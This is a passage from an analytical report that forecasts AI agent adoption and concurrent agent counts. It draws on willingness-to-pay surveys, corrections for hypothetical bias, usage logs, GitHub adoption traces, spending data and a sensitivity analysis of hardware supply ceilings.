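Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much of each task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Respondents chose "none" in 16% of cases and "the entire amount" in 15%. They were most willing to hand over communication tasks completely (25%) and most likely to refuse any help with mental health (32%). A forecaster could therefore estimate the share of adopters at 15% by counting only full delegation, or at 84% by counting any delegation at all.

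When counting agents, the right measure is usually whether people would delegate any of a task, even if they keep some control over it. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Waiting for approval reduces the share of time that agent spends working, but it still has to run and still counts as one agent.

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers almost the same question about 844 tasks from their own occupations, after having them consider job security and how much they enjoyed each task. On a five-point scale, the average answer was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks, but it reached 4, meaning "a lot", for only 7%. Among the participants, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI at work, most often because they didn't trust it to be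 accurate or reliable.

The 46.1% can't replace F in the threshold model because it is a share of tasks, not workers, and the survey question didn't mention a price. In most jobs the employer would decide whether to buy an agent and would pay for it. The survey is more useful for finding the kinds of work where employees might resist agents.

### Wording and samples

Other consumer surveys give very different impressions of demand:

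- EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* cites a YouGov survey in which 71% of American adults said they wouldn't pay extra for AI assistant features.
- MediaPost reports that 35% of American consumers would pay for a "fully impartial" AI assistant.
- Visa's *The rise of agentic AI* gives results from Canada in September 2025, where 18% would use an agent to find and book a restaurant and 17% to buy groceries.
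- Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* finds that three-quarters of online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada are uncomfortable letting an agent complete a purchase and pay on its own.

A demand curve should include only survey answers about paying. Someone who is uncomfortable with automatic payments might still buy an agent that asks before it spends. In the YouGov survey, at most 29% would pay more than nothing, which gives one point on the curve. Wheeler and colleagues' figure for the same point is 69.5%. Much of the difference is probably because they asked AI users about specific tasks, while YouGov asked the general public about "features".

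EMARKETER also concludes that resistance is growing, because only 45% refused to pay in an earlier YouGov survey. But the earlier question was about smartphone features, so the change in wording could explain the increase.

Surveys about agents are especially prone to oversampling enthusiasts. In *Will Agents Replace Us?*, Balic (2025) found that 23% of 130 respondents were already deploying agents. Recruitment took place mostly at an online event about coding with AI, and Balic warns that this probably biased the sample.

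### What firms say they will do

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. These figures cover AI of any kind, not only agents.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census Bureau's adoption figure of 18% for the end of 2025 with the 78% found in a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives. The figures differ mainly because the Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees. The Atlanta survey weights firms by their number of employees, and more than half of employees work at firms with at least 250. A forecaster who multiplies by agents per firm needs the share of firms that use AI, while one who multiplies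 by agents per employee needs the share of workers who do. For the share of workers, 78% is too high for a best guess, because not everyone at an adopting firm uses AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce said they used generative AI at work.

Firms have become fairly accurate at predicting their use of AI six months ahead. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares what businesses told the Census Bureau they expected with what they reported six months later. TechInformed gives some of the figures. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. They predicted nearly twice the actual growth, though their forecast of the share itself was only about 10% too high. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. Firms in finance and professional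 services underestimated how much their use would grow.

A change in the survey's wording shifted reported AI use by much more than these forecasting errors. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. When it began asking about use in any business function, reported use almost doubled.

Longer-term plans are more ambitious and harder to check. In a 2026 Deloitte survey, nearly three-quarters of organisations planned to use agents at least moderately within two years. A good record of meeting six-month plans is weak evidence that organisations will meet two-year plans, and "moderately" could mean a few agents or thousands.

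### The forecasts from IDC and Gartner

Two market-research firms have forecast how many agents businesses will use. IDC forecasts more than 1 billion active agents by 2029, up from about 25 million in 2025, which is growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Gartner (2026) predicts that the average company in the Global Fortune 500, a list of the world's largest companies by revenue, will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Across all 500 companies, that is growth from fewer than 7,500 agents to more than 75 million, or more than 20-fold a year.

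The two forecasts can't be counting the same thing. If they were, the 500 largest companies' share of the world's agents would rise from less than 0.03% in 2025 to about 19% by 2028, if IDC's total grows at a constant rate.

Gartner doesn't define an agent in its announcement, but its advice suggests it uses the term broadly. It recommends setting rules for who may create and share agents, keeping an inventory that includes those made without approval, and retiring redundant ones. The 500 companies employ about 70 million people, so the forecast amounts to roughly one agent per employee. That seems plausible if an agent is something an office worker can set up in a few minutes and then forget. At the low level of activity that IDC's figures imply, 75 million agents would average about 300,000 concurrent sessions.

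IDC also expects the tokens for all these agents to cost more than $68 billion a year by 2029, or about $68 per agent. That is less than $6 a month, close to the $5 that Wheeler and colleagues' median respondent would pay to automate one task. But at 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day, $68 billion a year comes to about $50 per million. This is further evidence that IDC's unit isn't the ordinary token, because OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in 2025, and IDC expects the cost of an agent's action to fall by 87%.

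IDC and Gartner both sell advice to the industry whose growth they predict, and a large forecast helps them sell it. IDC addresses its forecast to technology vendors and urges them to act now, while Gartner uses its forecast to introduce six steps for managing "agent sprawl". The forecasts may still be right, but neither firm has published enough of its method for an outsider to reproduce the totals. Claw Times reports that Gartner drew its estimate from several surveys. If so, the estimate could have the same wording and sampling problems as the surveys above.

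### Correcting for hypothetical bias

Survey respondents don't have to spend the money they say they would, so their answers can differ from what they actually pay. Economists call this gap hypothetical bias and measure it by dividing the average price people say they would pay for a product by the average price people actually pay for it.

Estimates of the ratio of stated to real values vary widely. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median of 1.35 across 83 comparisons, but a mean of 2.60, because a few ratios were very high. They also re-examined an earlier analysis with an average of about 3. Two of its ratios were above 25, both from a single study that used different methods to measure the stated and real values. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*,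 left out public goods, such as environmental protection, and found an average overstatement of only 21%.

Three other reviews found larger gaps. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered 131 studies and found stated spending was almost twice real spending. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* also reports a factor of two, and *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports a factor of 3.2.

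To apply a correction, suppose that everyone overstates by the same factor, h. Someone who says $40 would then really pay $40 / h, and the corrected demand curve is

F(p) = F_stated(h × p)

With h = 2, the share of people who would actually pay $20 is the share who said they would pay at least $40. The table applies each factor to Wheeler and colleagues' curve.

| Source of the factor | h | Share who would pay $20 a month for one task |
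|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 18% |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 1.21 | 14% |
| Murphy and colleagues, median | 1.35 | 13% |
| Penn and Hu | about 2 | 8% |
| *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* | 3.2 | 5% |

The correction applies to the price, not the share of adopters. At $5 a month, about half of the answers qualify without a correction. With h = 2, only the 32% who said at least $10 qualify, whereas halving the share would give 25%.

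The choice of factor could decide whether the typical respondent buys an agent that does everything. The median answers add up to $44. Dividing that by 2 gives $22, just above the $20 price, but dividing it by 3.2 gives only $14.

### Why a factor from other goods may not transfer

Hypothetical bias varies by product. In Schmidt and Bijmolt's model, people asked directly overstate what they would pay by 9% for everyday products and by 28% for speciality goods, which take a lot of effort to choose. An AI agent could belong in either group. For someone who already pays for a chatbot, it is a small addition to a familiar service, but someone who has never used AI would have to learn what it does and whether to trust it. Schmidt and Bijmolt found no significant difference in bias between innovations and established products after controlling for other characteristics. Murphy and colleagues point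 out that no comprehensive theory explains hypothetical bias, so a forecaster can't work out which correction to apply to a new kind of product.

Subscriptions add further complications because customers can cancel after a month and may stop paying if a free version is good enough. The product can also change a lot between the survey and the date being forecast.

Measuring the bias on AI itself would be better. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants bid for weekly subscriptions to four AI models, and the researchers then chose one model at random. Anyone who had bid at least the cost of providing that model could buy the subscription at cost, and lower bidders got nothing. Because a bid can't change the price, participants do best by bidding the most they would pay. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which people bid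 for the chance to use an AI tool and earn $0.50 if they completed a task. Those bids depend on how likely people think the tool is to succeed, so they are less useful for estimating what a subscription is worth.

A forecaster could ask one random group what they would hypothetically pay for an AI subscription and ask another for binding bids. The ratio of the two averages would be a correction factor, though only for the models and people in the experiment.

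### When people use what they said they would refuse

Surveys can also underestimate demand. In 16 of Schmidt and Bijmolt's 115 comparisons, people said they would pay less than they really did. People who refuse an agent in a survey because they have never seen one work may also change their minds later, when the technology improves or their colleagues start using it. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted to hand over more of it, though some may have tried AI because they already disliked the task.

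Some people will start using agents without making the choice a survey presents. IDC expects more than 40% of business applications to have agent features by 2027, so many workers will get agents through software their employer already buys.

According to Parks Associates, 22% of consumers in American households with internet access reported using a paid generative AI tool in the second quarter of 2026, up from 15% at the end of 2024. Some of them had access through an employer. This is consistent with the YouGov survey, in which up to 29% of respondents hadn't refused to pay. But if paid use keeps rising at the same pace, it will pass 29% around the end of 2027, and will probably include some people who had said they wouldn't pay.

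Dividing stated prices by a factor h greater than 1 can therefore make an upper bound too low, even if it improves a best guess, so an upper bound should use an h of 1 or less. If people would actually pay twice what they say, h is 0.5, and the share who would pay $20 for one task rises from 18% to 32%.

Even that correction leaves out everyone who answered $0, since zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, 30.5% of the monthly prices were $0, but respondents refused all help in only 16% of cases, so many of the $0 answers came from people who wanted an agent's help but wouldn't pay for it. If the price could fall close to zero, a safer upper limit for this sample is 84%, the share of cases in which respondents wanted at least some help.

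## Checking adoption assumptions against actual use

A survey can't show whether people who say they want an agent ever run one. For that, a forecaster needs accounts, usage logs and payments, which bear on different factors in the demand estimate. Counted in concurrent sessions, the estimate is

average sessions = M × F × k × u

The first three factors are market size, the share who adopt (F) and the number of agents per adopter (k), all from the threshold model, and u is utilisation. The number of accounts is a check on F, and logs are a check on k and u. Payments can be used to check how demand responds to price, but only if users pay for each extra agent.

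Caps and waiting lists can reduce all of these numbers except M, so the best evidence about the upper end of demand comes from people who face few limits. OpenAI's own staff are the closest recorded case to open access.

### OpenAI's staff

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, to compare people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's employees, who can use as much AI as they like. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of employees' combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% for organisational users and 16.5% for individuals.

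In one week of June, 28.6% of employees using Codex had at least five agents running at once at some point, and 10.7% never had more than one. On June 11, the median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total had recently reached about 71 hours a day, up nearly 88% since early April. That equals about three agents running around the clock. The earlier calculation, which treated every adult as such a heavy user, assumed 2.5 agents each. Using 71 hours raises the result from 13 billion concurrent sessions to 15 billion.

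But k and u should be averages across all adopters, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an average for one group, the company's research organisation. By mid-August, it was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Over a five-day week, that is 124 hours of agent time per person, or about three-quarters of a session running nonstop. If the world's 3.5 billion workers all used agents this much, they would need 2.6 billion concurrent sessions. That exceeds Li and Bye's highest estimate of what the chips could run, 1.9 billion, so hardware would be the limit.

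Use is also growing quickly. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, published by Epoch AI, values the researchers' use at API prices, which are what outside developers pay per token. The doubling time comes from breakpoint fits, which let the growth rate change at certain dates. In the simplest version, with one break at time τ, usage y follows

log₂ y(t) = a + b₁t before the break

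log₂ y(t) = a + b₁τ + b₂(t − τ) after it

and the recent doubling time is 1/b₂.

OpenAI's published figures give a similar rate. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, up from $14 in late March, according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about the software industry. That is a 43-fold increase in about 20 weeks, or one doubling every 26 days.

The growth wasn't steady, though. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes OpenAI's chart as rising to about $150 by June, staying level into July and then climbing steeply to roughly $600. Willison's best guess is that the jump came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A fit starting in July would give a much shorter doubling time than one starting in March.

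Spending can also rise because people switch to a more expensive model, without running more agents. Here, running time rose too. Before June, the research organisation's agents worked fewer hours in total than its people did, so the August ratio of 3.1 agent hours to each human hour means that agent time at least tripled in about 11 weeks, doubling every seven weeks or faster.

Nobody should extend monthly doubling very far. Another year of it would take the median researcher from $600 to almost $2.5 million a day.

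### A poor sample of the public

OpenAI's employees differ from most people in nearly every way that affects adoption. They know the models well, do most of their work on computers, and get help from colleagues who have already worked out how to use agents. They also don't pay for what they use, whereas usage at $600 a day would exhaust the average adult's yearly income of $23,380 in 39 days. OpenAI also counts people who manage projects or build infrastructure as "researchers."

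All these figures come from the company that sells the product, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (2026) points out. Johnston and colleagues mention an internal push to use Codex, with training sessions and regular feedback, although the article criticises their paper for not addressing whether OpenAI encourages its staff to use it. Employees may also run more agents if managers pay attention to the numbers. Since April 2026, Meta has had a leaderboard of token use by team, which rewards teams for using tokens whether or not the work is worth the cost.

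These peculiarities are an advantage when estimating the upper tail. An upper bound assumes effortless, immediate and heavy use, and OpenAI comes closer to that than any other organisation with published data. If OpenAI has exaggerated its figures, a bound based on them will be too high, which is safer than one that is too low.

The data also suggest that adoption can be very fast. In January 2026, employees in OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI output, and a month later about 75%. Assuming that everyone adopts immediately may therefore overstate the number of users by only a few months' growth, at least for office workers whose employers pay for the agents and provide training.

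One person can use much more AI than OpenAI's heaviest ordinary users do. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 of AI a day. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports on Peter Steinberger, whose bill came to about $43,000 a day. Steinberger created OpenClaw, an open-source program for running autonomous agents, and has since joined OpenAI.

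### How many agents other people run

Two sets of logs show how many agents people outside OpenAI run at once. Johnston and colleagues counted Codex agents as concurrent if they worked in different threads and overlapped for at least 30 seconds. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* counts simultaneous sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over 30 days. Jellyfish sells software for managing engineering teams. The table shows the largest number of agents each user ran at the same time.

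| Users | Never more than one | Never more than two | Heaviest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals on Codex | 63.9% | more than 81% | – |
| Organisations on Codex | 67.4% | more than 83% | – |
| Claude Code users | – | 84% | 4.7% reached four or more |
| OpenAI's staff on Codex | 10.7% | – | 28.6% reached five or more |

The Codex figure in the second column is a minimum, because Johnston and colleagues report only that most users who ran agents in parallel never ran more than two at once. The figures from the logs are still close, although the logs cover different products and periods. About five in six users outside OpenAI never ran three agents at once.

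Even these peaks overstate k, because people seldom stay at them for long. Across all the companies in Jellyfish's data, more than one agent was working for only 6.1% of active time. People who reached four or more agents spent over 80% of their active time with just one. If we assume their peak was four, they averaged about 1.3 agents while active. Multiplying the number of these users by their peak would overstate how many agents they run at once by a factor of at least three.

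Utilisation is also low. The median Claude Code user in the top group was active for 32.5 hours in 30 days, or 4.5% of the time. Among people who never ran two agents at once, the median was 0.7 hours. The income example in the threshold model assumed that everyone who buys an agent uses it for two hours a day, or 60 hours in 30 days. That is nearly twice the median in the top group, though a bit less than the median OpenAI employee's 2.5 hours a day.

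Jellyfish's counts leave out subagents, which a session starts by itself to handle parts of a task, while OpenAI's August figures for parallel agents include them. The omission matters more as agents delegate more, since one visible session may then occupy several times as much hardware. Johnston and colleagues also leave out agents that run from automated scripts, which may be the ones that run day and night.

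Jellyfish suggests that limited attention keeps people from running more agents, because someone who has to answer questions and check results can supervise only a few. OpenAI's data fit this explanation. In the six months before its September publication, more than half of its researchers' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

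That limit may loosen as agents work for longer without help. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users gave it at least one task that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, the share was 25.6%. An upper bound that uses values of k or u from today's logs could therefore soon be too low.

Current use is small compared with the supply of chips. The Next Web reported five million weekly Codex users in June 2026. If they had all run agents as much as OpenAI's research organisation did in August, an average of about 3.7 million sessions would have been active at a time. The true number must have been far lower, because most users run one agent occasionally. Codex is only one product, but reaching even the bottom of Stewart's range for top models would take about seven others of the same size, all with unusually heavy users.

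### Coding agents on GitHub

Usage logs belong to the companies that sell agents, but anyone can inspect public software projects for signs that agents worked on them. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for traces of more than 50 coding agents.

Some traces are files in the project. Developers often write instructions for an agent, such as how to run the tests or which style to follow, in a file with a standard name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Other files set the agent's permissions. The researchers also looked at commits, the individual changes that make up a project's history. Many agents add a line to the commit message naming themselves as a co-author, and a few are listed as the author.

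By February 21, 2026, 12.08% of the projects had file traces. The researchers then report a "further 11.51%" with commit traces. Adding the two gives 23.59%, but their estimate of the total is 22.20%. The figures fit if the 11.51% is a share of the projects without file traces:

12.08% + 11.51% × (100% − 12.08%) = 22.20%

The estimate misses developers who hide their agents. Claude Code, for example, has a setting that removes its name from commits, and a developer can keep instruction files out of the shared project. If a share z of adopting projects leaves no trace, then

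true adoption = visible adoption / (1 − z)

Robbes and colleagues' high estimate of 28.66% would be correct if slightly more than a fifth of adopting projects left no trace.

The researchers date the rapid growth from March 2025, so more than a fifth of projects adopted within about a year. This is very fast for a new technology. An average Bass curve reaches only 4% of eventual adopters in that time.

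But the 22% is a share of projects, so we can't use it in place of F. A project with 50 contributors counts as an adopter if one of them uses an agent and leaves a trace. A single developer can also own a dozen projects. Robbes and colleagues find that some projects use agents for a large part of their work, but even from that we can infer little about how many agents are running at once.

Public projects are also an unusual sample of work, because companies keep most of their code private and many public projects are hobbies or coursework. Programmers were the first group to use agents heavily, so adoption is probably much higher among them than in most other jobs.

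### Which occupations delegate

For other kinds of work, *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) uses the skill files that people publish on GitHub. A skill file is a reusable set of instructions for an agent doing a particular job, such as preparing a monthly report. The researchers started with 3.8 million files from 195,841 accounts in July 2026. They removed duplicates and files that they couldn't retrieve, that were unrelated to work or that weren't in English, which left about 888,000. They then measured how close the remaining files' descriptions were in meaning to nearly 18,000 task statements in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and averaged the results for each of 748 occupations.

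Their index is closer to measures of what AI can technically do than to measures of what people ask chatbots about, so forecasters who use chatbot logs to guess which occupations will adopt agents may pick the wrong ones. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution: measures based on chat logs tend to put too many chats into generic activities that occur in many occupations.

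More surprisingly, the index rises with wages among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less but falls with wages among those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that the best-paid experts may do work that is hard to specify in advance, or may have enough control over their jobs to delay automating them.

This is a problem for the income example, which assumes that people are more likely to adopt an agent the more they earn. Income may be a reasonable guide to who can afford an agent, but a less reliable guide to who has work they want to hand over. The example still works as an upper bound because it already counts every highly paid person as an adopter.

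The index can't provide a value for F because it only compares occupations with each other, and the people who publish skill files are mostly technically skilled early adopters. The number of files also isn't the number of agents. There were about 19 files per account, but one agent can use all 19, and some may never have been run.

Bick and colleagues' survey of American workers shows that people in the same job differ in whether they use generative AI. Workers use it in many occupations and tasks, but within most of these, fewer than half have adopted it. A model that gives each occupation a single adoption threshold would have everyone in that occupation adopt on the same day, so thresholds need to vary within occupations as well as between them.

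### The general public

In polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). These figures are self-reported and cover every kind of AI. The 19% probably includes most of the people who use AI regularly enough for an agent to be worth setting up, but many of them may only want a chatbot.

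On October 21, 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. That is about 3% of the adults in the two countries. With average values, Bass's model gives just over a million adopters by then, even assuming that every adult eventually adopts, so Meta's count is more than eight times as high. Many of these people probably already used Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, so they could try Muse with little effort.

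The number of agents running at once from 10 million accounts depends on how much people use them. If each account's agent worked for two hours a day, there would be about 830,000 concurrent sessions on average. At one hour a week, there would be about 60,000. Some people will have set up an account out of curiosity and never gone back. To estimate concurrent sessions, a forecaster needs the number of accounts active each week and the hours that their agents run.

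Downloads are an even less reliable measure of use than accounts. Amplifying (2026), which tracks the use of coding agents, finds that developers and their systems normally download Codex about 6 million times a week from npm, a public library of software packages. For one week in spring 2026, daily downloads jumped 30- to 50-fold, to between 13 and 46 million, and then quickly returned to normal. The number of users can't have risen and fallen that sharply. Automated systems often download a package again each time they build or test a program, so one badly configured system can produce a huge number of downloads without adding any users.

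### What people spend

Most people who use agents pay a fixed monthly fee, so another hour of agent time costs them nothing until they reach a cap. According to The Next Web's article on OpenClaw, OpenAI lets the program's 3.2 million users run agents through a $23 monthly subscription. Anthropic stopped subscribers to its Pro and Max plans from using OpenClaw and similar programs because it concluded that flat fees couldn't sustain agents that make thousands of requests a day. Steinberger's bill for one month equaled the monthly revenue from about 56,000 of the $23 subscriptions.

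Heavy use under a flat fee doesn't show that people would run as many agents if they had to pay what each one costs to run. Usage caps hide demand from people who would pay for more. A subscription that is both subsidized and capped could therefore make demand look higher or lower than it would be under open access, and the size of each effect is hard to work out from the logs.

A better test would compare the same people's use before and after a price change. When a company moves customers from a flat fee to a charge per token, the drop in how long their agents run shows how much of that use depended on the subsidy. Companies that sell agents presumably have this data, and publishing it would help forecasters more than another count of users.

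Total revenue is a rough check on how much people are willing to spend. The income-based limit on demand, D ≤ sY / p, assumed that s, the share of all income spent on agents, could reach 2%. Stewart gives annualised revenues for Anthropic, OpenAI and six leading Chinese developers totalling about $116 billion, or roughly 0.1% of the world's $122 trillion income. At $240 a year per agent, that would pay for about 480 million agents, compared with 10 billion at 2%. The total includes chatbots and sales to businesses but omits large sellers such as Google, so it can't give a precise value for s. But spending would have to grow about 20-fold to reach the assumed limit.

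### Which observations would refute a bound

An upper bound on adoption is wrong only if actual use exceeds it. A forecast that at most 43% of adults will run agents at $20 a month would be wrong if 50% did, but only loose if 5% did. The table applies this test to four assumptions.

| Assumption | Would refute it | Would only show that it is loose |
|---|---|---|
| At most 43% of adults pay $20 a month for an agent | Paying, active users exceed 43% of adults | Most people who can afford an agent don't buy one |
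| Adopters average at most 2.5 nonstop sessions each | Total agent time exceeds 60 hours a day per adopter | Most users never run three agents at once |
| Adoption is no faster than an average Bass curve | Active users exceed the curve at any date | Active users stay below the curve |
| People spend at most 2% of all income on agents | Spending on agents exceeds 2% of income | Spending is 0.1% of income |

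Observed use can test an adoption assumption only if the two match in unit, price and access. Ten million Muse accounts refute a limit on running agents only if more agents are running than the limit allows. Use by people who pay nothing can't refute a limit on demand at $20 a month. If a service has a waiting list, low use doesn't show that the limit is higher than it needs to be, because nobody knows how many people would have used the service without the list.

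An assumption that overestimates adoption can still give a valid upper bound. Suppose a company offered agents at $20 a month with no caps, and after several years most people earning over $12,000 a year still hadn't bought one. The rule that people adopt an agent once it costs less than 2% of their income would then be wrong. The upper bound based on it would still hold, though a forecaster could now replace it with a lower one.

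One factor can also be wrong without the total being wrong. If adopters averaged five sessions each, but only a tenth as many people adopted as the forecaster assumed, the bound would still hold. To refute the total, someone would have to count more running agents than the bound, or show that the factors multiply to a higher number.

The assumption about speed fits the evidence so far worst. GitHub projects adopted coding agents, and people opened Muse accounts, much faster than a Bass curve with average values from older products predicts. Project adoption and account openings don't measure active users, but a forecaster who needs an upper bound for a date a year or two away shouldn't rely on those averages.

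The limit of 2.5 sessions per adopter may be the next to fail, at least inside OpenAI. If agent time in its research organisation kept doubling every seven weeks after mid-August, the average there passed 2.5 sessions per person during November 2026. That would remove the reason for choosing 2.5, which was that hardly anyone runs more, although the limit could still hold for the world as a whole, where most users run one agent for a few hours a month. The forecaster would then have to set k above the average for the group that uses agents most, with room for growth up to the forecast date, or use the supply of chips to bound the forecast instead.

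## How the estimate changes with cost

The largest uncertainty in the supply ceiling is which model the agents use. Li and Bye's top-tier agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, or 33 to 167 million nonstop sessions. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same chips raises this to 1.9 billion sessions, 11 to 57 times as many. A sensitivity analysis compares this difference with the effects of the other assumptions, which helps a forecaster decide which assumptions deserve more work.

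### Varying one factor at a time

The simplest analysis varies one factor from a low to a high value and keeps the rest fixed. The table starts from an estimate of 1.9 billion agents, which assumes 33 million chips, all running DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20 million | 50 million | 2.5 | 1.1 to 2.9 billion |
| Share of chips running agents | 20% | 100% | 5 | 380 million to 1.9 billion |
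| Workload and serving software | a fifth of the benchmark result | three times the benchmark result | 15 | 380 million to 5.7 billion |
| Model | 1 agent per chip | 57 agents per chip | 57 | 33 million to 1.9 billion |

The low estimate for the number of chips allows for a delay of about six months in installing them, and the high estimate comes from the sales trend. For workload and software, the low estimate allows for sessions with five times as much context, and the high estimate is doubleAI's threefold gain. These ranges are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose wider ones.

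### Varying all the factors together

Because the supply ceiling is a product, its logarithm is a sum:

log S = log C + log f + log a

If the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add. Suppose that each range in the table is a 90% interval and that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve. Let w be the logarithm of high ÷ low for one factor. The width of the 90% interval for the total is then

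W = √(0.40² + 0.70² + 1.18² + 1.76²) = 2.26

The median is 83 million agents, and the interval runs from 6 million to 1.1 billion, a range of about 180-fold. Multiplying the four low values gives 800,000 agents and multiplying the four high values gives 8.6 billion, a range of more than 10,000-fold. An upper bound should still use 8.6 billion, but it is loose, since the true number would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of exceeding it.

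The model accounts for 60% of the variance in the estimate, the workload and software for 27%, the share of chips for 10% and the number of chips for 3%. Knowing exactly how many chips manufacturers will ship would narrow the range only from 180-fold to 170-fold. A decent guess about the length of agents' contexts would improve the estimate more than months of work on the supply of memory.

The choice of model is partly a choice of what to count, so averaging over models can produce a meaningless number. The median across models, 83 million, describes neither top models nor cheap ones. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median is 620 million, with an interval from 120 million to 3.2 billion. For a top model that runs one agent per chip, the median is 11 million, with an interval from 2 million to 57 million. The two intervals don't overlap, so a forecaster should publish both estimates.

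The formula for W works only for simple products of bell-shaped uncertainties. A simulation can handle other cases:

1. Draw a value for each factor from its distribution.
2. Multiply the values to get the supply ceiling, and calculate the demand ceiling from its own factors.
3. Record the smaller of the two.
4. Repeat this at least 10,000 times and read off the percentiles.

A simulation can also respect limits that a bell curve ignores. For example, the share of chips that run agents can't exceed 100%.

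### When the factors are related

Both methods give misleading results if related factors are treated as independent. Strong demand for agents would lead owners to give agents a larger share of the chips and to spend more on serving software. If these two factors have a correlation of 0.5, the range for a fixed model widens from 27-fold to 49-fold.

Other relationships narrow the range. If memory becomes scarce, fewer chips can be made, but developers have more reason to design models that need less memory, so each chip could run more agents. Dean projects that a leading AI company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year, the product of 2.25-fold growth in the world's total and 1.5-fold growth in the company's share. If the world's total grows more slowly than expected, the richest company may outbid its rivals and increase its share faster, which would partly offset the slower growth.

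Changing one factor at a time can also hide a factor that matters. When demand limits deployment to fewer agents than the available chips could run, varying the number of chips has no effect on the estimate. A forecaster might then conclude that chips don't matter, although they could matter a great deal if demand were ten times as high.

Price affects both the supply and demand ceilings, so each run of the simulation should draw one price and use it throughout. Otherwise some runs will combine the supply of a cheap model with the demand for an expensive one.

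### Why the reason for a price cut matters

A lower running cost can raise the number of agents in two ways. If a developer can run a model on a tenth of the hardware, each chip can run ten times as many agents, which raises the supply ceiling. If the developer passes on the saving, more people also find an agent worth its price, which raises the demand ceiling.

A fall in price or cost can increase only demand or only supply. If a developer cuts its price by accepting a smaller profit margin, demand increases, but the chips can run no more agents than before. Better software lets the same chips run more agents, but it attracts no new customers if the developer keeps the whole saving. A forecaster therefore needs to know why the price fell before changing the supply ceiling.

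### How fast the cost of AI is falling

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. They used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found the cheapest model that could reach each score at different dates. For example, in January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

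The cost of a given level of performance falls at different rates for different tasks, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The rate also depends on how long ago AI first reached that level. Costs fall 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the decline slows steadily, a new capability becomes roughly 300 times cheaper in its first two years, while one that is already two years old becomes at most about 22 times cheaper in the next two. Applying a rate of 13-fold a year to every model would therefore underestimate the early price cuts and overestimate the later ones.

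Most of this decline comes from causes other than cheaper chips, such as smaller models, better software and lower margins. Epoch AI (2026) finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves nearly a ninefold improvement from the other causes. If margins stayed the same, each chip could run up to nine times as many agents of a given ability after a year, which would raise the supply ceiling faster than growth in chip sales does.

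### Why running an agent may not get cheaper as fast

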